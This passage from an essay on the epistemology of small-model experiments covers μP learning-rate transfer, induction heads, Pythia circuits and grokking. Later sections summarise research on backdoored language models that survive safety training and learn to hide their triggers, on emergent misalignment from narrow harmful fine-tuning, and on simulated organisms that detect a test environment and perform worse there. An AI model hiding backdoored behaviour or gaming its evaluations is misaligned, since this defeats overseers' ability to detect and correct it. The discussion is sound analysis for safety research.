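In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers to classify images, at widths from 256 to 8,192, starting from random weights of the usual size. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest or made training fail outright. Transformers trained on text were unstable in the same way. Within each comparison, the networks shared their architecture, data and training rule and differed only in width. Someone who knows about this shift and finds that a rate is best at width 256 therefore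 has reason to think it is not best at 8,192.

The trouble arises because each unit adds up contributions from all the units before it, so the same change to every weight has a larger total effect in a wider layer. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, *n* hidden units, one output and no nonlinear step:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

Under the usual rules, the input weights *u* start with variance 1 and the output weights *v* with variance 1/n, which keeps the output at a moderate size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each *v* and θv to each *u*, where θ depends on the network's error. The sum in brackets then changes by about

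θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θ(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ θn + θ.

If θ is 0.1, the change is about 26 at width 256 and about 819 at width 8,192.

Dividing the learning rate by *n* doesn't fully solve the problem. The first term becomes θ, as desired. But the second term, which comes from updating the input weights, becomes θ/n. At width 8,192, it contributes only about 0.00001, so the input weights hardly learn. In a transformer, the corresponding weights are the embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

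### A scaling rule from infinite width

Yang and Edward Hu had found a better rule by studying what happens to a network as its width goes to infinity. They looked for a limit in which every layer's updates change the internal representations as much as possible without making them diverge, rather than the limit in which the representations hardly change. Each type of weight then needs its own scaling with width. They called the resulting rules the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

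In the example, μP starts the output weights with variance 1/n² and gives them a learning rate of 1/n, while the input weights get a rate of *n*. The change after one step is now

(θ/n)(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θn(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ θ + θ,

or about 0.2 at either width.

The exponents differ for transformers trained with Adam, because Adam already adjusts the size of each step. Suppose a proxy of width 256 trains best at a learning rate of 0.008, and the target is sixteen times wider.

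| | Proxy, width 256 | Target, width 4,096, usual rules | Target, width 4,096, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embedding | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate, output weights | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Starting variance, hidden weights | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 |
| Starting variance, output weights | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/65,536 |

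The μP rules also divide the dot product of a query and a key by their dimension *d* instead of √d. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to *d*.

A developer who follows these rules has to choose only one base rate, here 0.008, and can hope that the proxy's best value will also suit the target. In the image experiment with μP, the best base rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

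### BERT-large and GPT-3

In the cleanest comparison, on machine translation, Yang and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings on a transformer a quarter as wide as the one they wanted to train, then copied the best combination to the full-width model. Training failed under the usual rules, but under μP the model reached a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Tuning the full-width model directly with the same amount of computation gave a median of 35.00.

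They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, using a proxy with 13 million. They tested 256 combinations of settings, which together took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a model using settings that other developers had already tuned well. When they copied settings from the proxy under the usual rules, training failed again.

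Their largest target was the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The proxy had about 40 million parameters and was 256 units wide, against 4,096 for the target. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. With the tuned settings, the large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained it with its original settings. On their whole set of tests, the tuned model was comparable to a GPT-3 model twice its size.

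Some of this improvement may not come from better settings. Yang and colleagues discovered afterwards that the retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake. They had also given the μP model more precise arithmetic, because the model kept failing without it. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the μP model did worse than the retrained model when given several examples first (74.7 per cent against 77.1). The GPT-3 result shows that the copied settings were good, but it is weak evidence about how much they helped.

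### Depth, proofs and failures

The theory behind μP covered changes in width. Yang and colleagues also transferred settings between networks with different numbers of layers, but supported this only with experiments. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the rules to depth. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and their rule multiplies each block's contribution by L^(−α), where L is the depth. Going from 2 layers to 128 divides each contribution by 64 if α is 1, and by 8 if α is 0.5. Earlier theoretical work had argued that no value of α would let settings transfer. Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128 when α was 1, but not when α was 0.5 or with μP alone. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), which uses somewhat different rules, reports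 transfer for every α from 0.5 to 1, so theory has not settled which values of α allow transfer.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best learning rate transfers across widths in a very simple kind of network, a deep linear network trained by plain gradient descent. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, the terms in η² and higher powers vanish as the network gets wider, which leaves a loss with a fixed minimum. With four trained layers and a single training example, scaled so that its input has average squared size 1, the best rate approaches 1/4. Hayou also proved that the best rate converges to a constant above zero after more steps, whereas under the usual rules it falls towards zero. *μpscaling small models* (2026) mentions no other formal proof of such transfer.

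Even where the best learning rate converges as networks get wider, it may converge too slowly to be useful. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) trained two-layer networks under μP on an artificial problem and found that the best rate changed abruptly at width 8,192. A developer who had stopped at a narrower network would have copied the wrong value. Transfer works well for many language models, and Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that this is because most of the fall in loss comes from changing the weights in a few directions, which are similar at every width and largely determine the best rate, while extra width helps reduce the loss along the other directions. Their measurements on transformers trained with Adam fit the conjecture. With Muon, the optimizer used for Kimi K2, the fall in loss was spread over many more directions.

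Other researchers have questioned whether μP works for the reason given in its theory. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how strongly updates to the weights change a layer's output. In the theory, the same proportional change to the weights is assumed to have a larger proportional effect on the output of a wider network, so a network sixteen times wider should make proportional changes a quarter as large. This assumption held only briefly at the start of training. Afterwards the effect was about the same at every width, so the proportional changes should have been the same size too.

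Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, kept them the same size. In the usual version that fraction depends on the learning rate, so when μP lowers the learning rate in wide networks it also weakens the decay, and the best learning rate then transfers poorly. Transfer worked well when Kosson and colleagues kept the fraction fixed. They think the theory's assumption fails because it comes from a limit in which width far exceeds the amount of data in each step. Their steps used about a million tokens, and their networks were at most about 6,000 units wide.

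Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared μP with a version of the usual rules in which every learning rate falls in proportion to width. They tested all sixteen combinations of the four differences between the two sets of rules and found that nearly all of μP's advantage came from not lowering the embedding's rate. Yang and colleagues had warned that a lower overall rate would stop wide models from learning their embeddings, so the finding supports part of the original explanation, although Kalra and Barkeshli call existing theory inadequate.

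The least favourable evidence comes from larger models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They set the hyperparameters of some by μP, using a 2-billion-parameter proxy. For others they used the ordinary rules and a learning rate extrapolated from a curve,

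η ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. On this curve, doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. They had fitted it to four sizes of network, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. At both target sizes, the models with the extrapolated rate did better on tests of general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues had to combine μP with other rules for experts, weight decay and longer training, so the fault may lie in one of those additions.

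### What the theory contributed

Yang and colleagues point out that, at the base width, the two sets of rules can describe exactly the same network. The rules differ in which large network they build from it, because "the same transformer, but sixteen times wider" has more than one meaning. μP works by using theory to choose a meaning under which the small network's best learning rate is informative about the large one, not by making the small network more like the large one.

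The theory suggests that the best learning rate converges as width grows. Hayou could calculate the limit for his linear networks, but nobody can do so for a transformer trained on text, so researchers have to train the proxy to find the rate. The shared architecture and training matter here because they let researchers use the proxy to estimate a value they can't derive from the equations.

By Winsberg's criterion, these tuning runs are a hybrid of simulation and experiment. Developers justify copying the learning rate partly by principles about how training behaves at the target's width, as a simulator would, and partly by the proxy being a transformer trained in the same way, as an experimenter would. Winsberg allows for such hybrids but expects them to be rare. This one is fairly common, since Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models whose developers used variants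 of μP.

Copying the best rate from a small network to a larger one had failed because developers didn't allow for how it changes with size. They can learn how it changes from a theory of infinite width or, as the curve of Zhou and colleagues shows, from a trend across several networks. If they use a trend, they have to trust that it continues.

A defender of Morgan could reply that even the theory rests on experiments. People trust μP because trained networks of different widths turned out to share a best learning rate. In 2022 there was no proof that they would, and Yang and colleagues called the success of transfer a puzzle. For transfer to be useful, the proxy must be wide enough that widening it further would barely change its best learning rate, but narrow enough that widening it would still improve its performance, or there would be no point in training the large model. Yang and colleagues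 couldn't explain why such widths exist. Since then, researchers have found that some of the theory's assumptions fail in practice.

I think the reply is right that experimental knowledge comes first, and Winsberg would agree, since he holds that experiments come before the principles simulations depend on. But the reply doesn't restore Morgan's claim that sharing the same stuff strengthens an inference. The experiments that support μP compared networks of several widths and established how their best learning rates are related. Without knowing that relation, a researcher with one narrow transformer would still have copied the wrong learning rate to the wide one, however much the two had in common.

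The reply does change our reason for trusting μP. μP now looks less like Newton's laws and more like artificial viscosity, a technique people use because it has worked, so we have less reason to trust it where nobody has tried it. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have validated μP on transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it on models with up to 10 billion, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K2. Success with one design also doesn't guarantee success with another. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the best learning rate did not transfer at all in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights and representations at a fixed length, until the researchers worked out new scaling rules for it.

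## Whether small and large networks belong to one kind

Winsberg's solar system example favours simulation partly because the simulator already has Newton's laws. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush thinks this is the wrong way to compare the two methods. In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, she gives the experimenter and the simulator the same question, skill and background knowledge. She argues that the experimenter is then better off when two conditions hold. First, the answer depends on a feature that neither of them knows, and that the experimenter doesn't need to know to interpret her result. Second, the object she experiments on and the target belong to a kind whose members can be expected to share that feature.

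### Gold foil and tyres

Roush's main example is the evidence Ernest Rutherford used in 1911 to argue that atoms have a nucleus. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden had fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms without their electrons, at thin gold foil and recorded where they landed. Physicists knew the charges of alpha particles and electrons, but not how the positive charge in an atom was arranged. In J. J. Thomson's popular model, it filled the atom evenly.

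Someone with exactly this knowledge could have tried to find the pattern by simulation. She could have made her simulated alpha particles respond correctly to charge, but she would have had to decide where in each atom to put the positive charge. Her program would have calculated the consequences of Thomson's model if she spread the charge out, and those of Rutherford's if she put it at the centre. Running both versions would not have told her how real alpha particles scatter. Geiger and Marsden didn't have to choose, because the charge in their gold atoms was already arranged in some way, and they could observe that a few of the particles came almost straight back.

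Guala said that an experimenter doesn't have to describe the causes that the experimental object and its target share. Roush calls this "blackboxing" and accepts that it is no advantage when researchers already know everything that makes a difference to the answer, as they very nearly do for planetary orbits.

She disagrees with Morgan and Guala about what justifies it. Geiger and Marsden could apply their result to other gold because gold is a natural kind, not because of shared material as such. Sharing a material isn't enough, since a tyre and a ball can both be rubber and move quite differently. It isn't necessary either, since a cube won't fit into a tube whose inside diameter equals the cube's side, whether the cube is wood or plastic. The kind also has to suit the question. "Human being" is too broad for predicting how a liver will react to a drug, so researchers may need a narrower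 group, such as men of 40 to 55 without hepatitis. But "mammal" is narrow enough for some questions about poisons, so researchers can use mice to answer them.

A defender of Morgan could reply that Roush has only improved the account of "stuff", since what makes an atom gold is a material fact about it. Roush answers that two atoms could contain the same amount of positive charge but in different arrangements. Physicists expected the same arrangement because they had good reason to think that atoms of one element are alike even in properties nobody has discovered. Much of this disagreement may be about words, but Roush's version is more useful because it requires researchers to say which properties they expect the object and target to share.

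Roush also allows the kind to be manufactured. Testers rate a tyre model by driving on a few examples, and customers can rely on the ratings even if the rubber recipe is a trade secret, because the factory makes every tyre the same way. Copies of a finished AI model are an even clearer case, since they all have the same parameters. But a small transformer and a frontier model may share only some properties, like a bicycle tyre and a lorry tyre from the same factory.

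The closest thing to such a product line is Pythia, a set of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in many sizes. According to *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), the models share a general architecture, an optimization method, and a standardized order of training data. If size makes no difference to some property, that should be easiest to see in these models.

### Control and specimens

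Roush's second condition is useful only if researchers can tell whether an object belongs to the right kind. In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy connect this to how researchers obtain the object. They argue that experiments are especially good at confirming hypotheses because they combine control with a specimen, a typical member of the class under study.

Their example is Isaac Newton's experiment with two prisms. Newton let sunlight through a hole in his shutter, spread it into a spectrum with one prism, and passed a small part of the spectrum through a second hole and another prism. Turning the first prism sent a different part of the spectrum to the second and changed where the light landed. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts. He had control because he could isolate a beam, change one thing and repeat the procedure. His beam was also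 a specimen because it had the same composition as other sunlight.

Someone running a simulation can have as much control as Newton but has no specimen, while a naturalist in the field may have specimens but usually can't control them. Currie and Levy, like Roush, deny that a specimen has to share its target's material, since being a predator or a parasite doesn't depend on what an animal is made of. Researchers must instead obtain the specimen in a way that doesn't favour unusual cases, most simply by random sampling. Newton just let in light through a hole in his shutter, but he had no reason to think that this light was unusual.

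Small networks allow excellent control. A researcher can keep the data fixed, delete one attention head, and retrain from another random start. But she builds her own small network rather than drawing one at random from the frontier models. If her target is all transformers trained on text, her network is a member of the class, but she is sampling only the small members, like a biologist who studies a species of fish by catching only the young.

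Currie and Levy don't think this kind of problem is hopeless. Biologists breed laboratory animals for convenience, then compare them with "wild-type" strains, which are closer to wild animals, to find out how much the breeding has changed. Researchers can do a similar check on networks by training the same design at several sizes and seeing whether the property of interest stays the same. Currie and Levy also allow Lenski's bacteria to be both specimens for questions about wild *E. coli* and a model for questions about the fossil record. A small transformer could likewise be a specimen for questions about one property but not another, so researchers have to check each property separately.

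### Induction heads

The most thoroughly studied property of this sort is the presence of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". A head in an earlier layer first adds to each token information about the token before it, as in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues. The induction head can then find the token that followed the earlier "cat" and copy it.

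Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't trace the mechanism through the weights of the large models, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. They showed each model a random string of tokens twice and checked which heads found and copied the right continuation.

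"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a difference of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. The final difference was about the same in small and large models.

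One-layer networks never formed induction heads and gained little from a longer text. This is what the mechanism predicts, because an induction head needs help from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing how attention works. They replaced the key of each token *j* by a mixture with the previous token's key,

k_j → σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1},

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single layer can now match on the previous token without help. One-layer networks with this change did learn in context, and deeper ones learned to do so earlier.

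The strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning came from deleting them. In small networks made only of attention, this removed almost all in-context learning. In small networks that also had feedforward blocks, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that they accounted for most of the learning. They did not delete heads in their full-scale models. For those, they relied mainly on the heads and the ability appearing together in training, and they rated this evidence as correlational and of medium strength. They had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, so the timing was also less exact.

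Olsson and colleagues did find suggestive examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random strings also matched words between English, French and German sentences. Another helped sort lines such as "April frog" and "blue cherry" into numbered categories, and gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. But they warned that larger models have room for other mechanisms that might form at the same time as induction heads and contribute more.

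### Function-vector heads

Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt carried out the missing deletions on twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which add a compact summary of the task to the model's computation. For instance, if the examples in a prompt pair words with their opposites, the summary represents something like "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples made no sense, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

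Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten examples of a task and a new case to solve, on 19 tasks in all. Deleting either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy, but heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other. The researchers therefore deleted induction heads while sparing the 2 per cent of heads that scored highest as function-vector heads. Models with more than a billion parameters then did about as well as when they lost the same number of random heads. Deleting function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened as models grew. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

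Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from different definitions of in-context learning. They measured it by how much the loss falls along a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though less so as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, deleting either type made no clear difference to this measure. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so induction heads may help a large model acquire the mechanism it later uses.

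Someone who had studied only a small transformer could have correctly inferred that large models contain induction heads but misjudged how much those models rely on them. The two claims need separate evidence, although both come from examining the same heads.

Studies from 2026 support this distinction but use models far below frontier size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined. On a scale where a random head would score about 0.01, each model's best head scored at least 0.87. Deleting that head made the model worse at completing copied text, but deleting the feedforward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but the same in its core principle. That fits the evidence that the heads exist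 at every size, but it doesn't show how much they contribute.

Factors other than size also affect how much a model depends on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with 3 billion parameters. Another started with 4 layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third had 28 distinct layers but ran eight of them twice. Deleting induction heads hurt the second and third models more than the ordinary one, both on tasks with examples and in predicting later tokens. In the model that grew, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that had formed in its early, shallow stages. So even if a frontier model had as many layers as one of these, how its developers built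 up those layers could change how much it depends on induction heads.

### Circuits in the Pythia models

Two networks could contain the same parts, such as induction heads, but combine them differently. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can account for its behaviour on a task. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". To test a proposed circuit, they ran it on this sentence while giving the rest of the network activations from a sentence in which Mary gave the drink. If the model still answered "Mary", the circuit was enough to explain the answer.

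The researchers looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Besides the task with names, the models had to choose a pronoun, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete the end date of a war with a year later than its start. The researchers accepted a circuit if it reproduced at least 80 per cent of the model's performance with no more than 5 per cent of the model's connections.

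For the task with names, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Their output goes to a second group of heads, which make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and those later heads copy "Mary". Other heads lower the probability of "John". To test whether larger models did the same, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, as a share of its dependence on all the heads that could have affected it. This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

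The circuits didn't match perfectly across model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The heads in a circuit could also change as a single model trained. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, but the overall algorithm remained stable.

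This is good evidence that the simple algorithm carries over within the Pythia family. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, partly because of what Currie and Levy would recognize as biased selection. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they say that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Researchers can't use a small network to find out how a large one does something the small one can't do. The range of sizes is also limited. The largest model whose circuits Tigges and colleagues examined has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but Kimi K2 has about 370 times as many as that largest model.

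The smallest Pythia model was also a problem in the later study *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compared circuits in models of five sizes. The four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave the right answer at least 92.9 per cent of the time. The 70-million-parameter model did so only 30 to 67 per cent of the time and differed from the others on several measures. A network that can barely do a task is a poor guide to networks that do it well, even if they belong to the same model family.

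### Solutions that differ between runs

Before comparing networks of different sizes, a researcher can check whether a property recurs when she retrains the same network from different random initial weights. If it doesn't, she has no reason to expect it in a larger network.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) made this comparison with modular addition and related operations. The network of Nanda and colleagues had added numbers modulo 113 by composing rotations at five frequencies. In four new runs on the same sums, networks relied on three or four frequencies each:

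| Run | Main frequencies | Variation in the outputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

Only frequency 56 appeared twice. Yet in every run, a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the variation in the outputs, which suggests that the networks had learned the same general method. The method explained less of the variation for some other operations. For the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, it accounted for only 46 to 68 per cent in three runs.

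Whether the four networks share a solution depends on how finely we describe it, and Parke had the same difficulty with "the same kind of stuff". Roush would say that the question determines how much detail is needed. A researcher can generalize from one run about whether networks compose rotations, but has to examine each network to edit a particular frequency. Researchers should still settle on a description before they look at the larger network, because otherwise they can keep loosening it until the two networks match.

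### Behaviour that changes with size

Some behaviour changes with size in ways that would mislead anyone who generalized from a small model. On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. For example, a model might have to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with a word other than the usual "fonder". A larger model may have memorized the saying more strongly and so be more likely to answer "fonder" anyway. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to collect such tasks and chose eleven. When Jason Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, only four of the eleven still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered as models grew. So a correctly measured trend across small models can reverse in larger ones.

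Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, raise a more serious problem. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models in 2024 and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. The backdoors often survived. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

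A developer who tested safety training on a small model might therefore see a backdoor disappear and wrongly conclude that the same training would remove it from a large one. The disappearance is weak evidence, because it could easily happen whether or not the large model would keep the backdoor. If the backdoor survived in the small model, that would be more informative, given the trend that Hubinger and colleagues found. But that trend comes from only a few models, and inverse scaling is a reason not to extend it very far.

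Emergent misalignment is a more encouraging case. In early 2025, researchers found that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with deliberate security flaws, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner and colleagues soon reproduced this in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work on open models had used 32 billion. With new training data, including bad medical advice, 99 per cent of their models' answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent before.

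This result supports using small models to study emergent misalignment, partly because the effect was found in large models first. Turner and colleagues already knew what it looked like and could check that they had produced it. Someone who discovered a similar effect in a small model, with no large one to compare, would have less reason to expect it elsewhere. The evidence shows that the effect occurs in small models too, but not that it is equally common at every size or that a treatment that works on a small model will work on a large one. For example, qk-layernorm worked on small transformers but didn't suit Kimi K2.

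### Which properties carry over

Transformers of different sizes belong to one kind for some purposes and not for others, so the case for generalizing has to be judged property by property:

| Property found in a small network | Comparison so far | Case for expecting it in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| It contains induction heads | One layer to 13 billion parameters | Good, given at least two layers |
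| It learns from examples mainly through induction heads | 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Poor, because their importance falls with size |
| It completes a simple sentence by a certain algorithm | 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Fair for easy tasks, unknown for hard ones |
| It uses particular heads or frequencies | Different runs, or one run over time | Very poor |
| Narrow harmful training makes it broadly misaligned | 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters | Good for the effect, weaker for how often it occurs |
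| Safety training removes its backdoor | Models of several sizes | Poor, because backdoors persist more in larger models |

Even the entries marked "good" require extrapolating far beyond the models studied. The largest model in which Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads is about one-eightieth the size of Kimi K2. Most work on heads and circuits also covers models only up to the end of pre-training, while frontier models go through further training stages that could change how they use what they have learned.

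Roush's argument gives the experimenter an advantage when a property carries over from small networks to large ones, because she can learn about it from a small network without knowing the mechanism behind it. But she has to know that it carries over. Geiger and Marsden could assume their gold was like other gold because chemists had long found that samples of an element behave alike. Nobody has a comparable record for transformers. A researcher usually has to train networks of several sizes to find out whether a new property changes with size, and the more it changes, the more she needs to understand the mechanism.

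## Surprise, and results built in by the experimenter

Roush's argument helps the experimenter only with properties that carry over from the object to the target. Morgan's second argument for experiments concerns what they can reveal. She grants that a mathematical model can surprise its maker, but the maker knows what went into it and so can in principle trace any result back to her own assumptions. An experiment can also *confound* the experimenter, which is Morgan's word for producing a result that is both unexpected and unexplainable within existing theory.

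### Chamberlin's market

Morgan's example is Chamberlin's classroom market of 1948, where people bargaining in pairs made more sales, at a lower average price, than the supply-and-demand model predicted. The result surprised Chamberlin so much that he came to doubt whether markets even tend towards equilibrium, where supply equals demand.

Part of his result can be derived without any people. In the earlier illustration, the model predicts 50 sales at a price of 50. A buyer who would pay 60 might meet a seller who wants at least 55 and settle on 57. That leaves a seller who wants 45 free to deal with a buyer who would pay 48. These four people make two sales, whereas in equilibrium only the buyer at 60 and the seller at 45 would trade. If everyone keeps looking for partners until no deal is left, there will be at least 50 sales and usually more. An economist could have discovered this by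 simulating random pairs.

The low price is harder to reproduce with a model. In a market this symmetrical, random pairs who split the difference would still trade at an average price of 50. A lower average would have to come from the participants themselves, for example from buyers bargaining harder than sellers.

### Over-taming and built-in justification

People can confound an experimenter only if her design leaves them free to do something she doesn't expect. If Chamberlin's rules had made everyone trade at the predicted price, he would have observed an equilibrium without testing the prediction. Morgan calls such behaviour "over-tamed", and advises anyone designing an experiment to ask where the participants can act independently.

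She compares this danger to what Marcel Boumans, a historian of economics, calls "built-in justification" in models. A modeller may build so much known behaviour into a model that it is bound to agree with the facts, and then treat the agreement as support. For example, a modeller might choose an equation's constants to fit ten years of prices and then cite the fit as evidence for the equation.

Both dangers lower the likelihood ratio. Let f be the probability that the design forces the result whatever the target is like. If the design doesn't force it, suppose the result appears with probability p when the target has the property and q when it doesn't. The ratio is then

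[f + (1 − f)p] / [f + (1 − f)q].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the ratio is 9 when f is 0, about 1.7 when f is 0.5, and 1 when f is 1, meaning the design is certain to force the result.

But if the result fails to appear, the design can't have forced it, so the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − q), or 1/9, for any f below 1. A result that goes against the design is therefore as strong as evidence as it would be in a completely free experiment. This is a reason to take Chamberlin's result seriously, since he set up his market with numbers from the model whose prediction failed.

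A single study can contain both kinds of result. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into their language models, so the presence of those backdoors is no evidence that frontier models have any. But they did not build in the backdoors' survival through safety training, which could have removed them.

### Whether a simulation can confound

Parke objects that the difference between surprise and confoundment lies in the researchers' minds. If we used this difference to separate experiments from simulations, the same study could be an experiment for one research community and a simulation for another. She prefers to ask what in the object produces the surprise. She distinguishes unexpected behaviour, which emerges during a study, from hidden mechanisms, which were in the object all along.

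Both experiments and simulations can produce unexpected behaviour. In 2007, physicists trying to make a heavy form of magnesium also produced aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. Parke's example from simulation is Avida, a program with self-copying digital organisms. Its users wanted a population that couldn't adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the original if its mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved a way of detecting the test environment and performed worse there, so the test missed their improvements. The researchers had written the program but didn't foresee this behaviour.

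Parke's main example of a hidden mechanism is the movement of genes from one place on a chromosome to another, which Barbara McClintock discovered in maize. Parke thinks simulations can contain hidden mechanisms too, at the level of the whole system. In the program Sugarscape, agents on a grid move to the nearest cell with the most sugar and eat it, and this simple rule produces migrations and unequal wealth. But she accepts that material systems are probably better for discovering hidden mechanisms at the molecular, atomic or individual level.

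Adrian Currie, who wrote with Levy about control and specimens, also finds two sources of surprise. Experiments typically surprise us by bringing our ideas into contact with new observations. Simulations typically surprise us by combining things we already believed and showing where they lead.

A trained network is more like Sugarscape than maize. The experimenter knows every operation it performs and can record every weight, so it has nothing like an undiscovered gene. Once she fixes the code, data and random seed, the outcome follows from what she put in, apart from small rounding differences, as Morgan says it does in a model. A small network therefore lacks the one advantage that Parke concedes to material systems. It may still confound researchers, because they can know every step of a computation without having a theory that explains the result.

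### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of mathematical operations. For division modulo 97, they trained it on half the table, and within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of those examples right. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, and it took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Its loss on the unseen examples kept rising until about step 100,000, so anyone watching the run would have had good reason to stop it before then.

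The team could predict some of their results. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same as adding modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. The network received each number as a meaningless symbol, so division should be about as hard to learn as subtraction, and the two did need about the same amount of data. The delay did not follow from any such argument. Researchers already knew of "double descent", in which the loss on unseen data rises and then falls again, but they considered it unusual. Power and colleagues had found a far more extreme case, which they could not fully explain.

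The researchers saw delayed generalization partly because of how they had designed the experiment. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. When they trained on more of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose almost together. To show how long the delay could be, they also trained for ten times as many steps as usual and removed weight decay. But their design did not guarantee that the network would generalize. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it never did so within the training they allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

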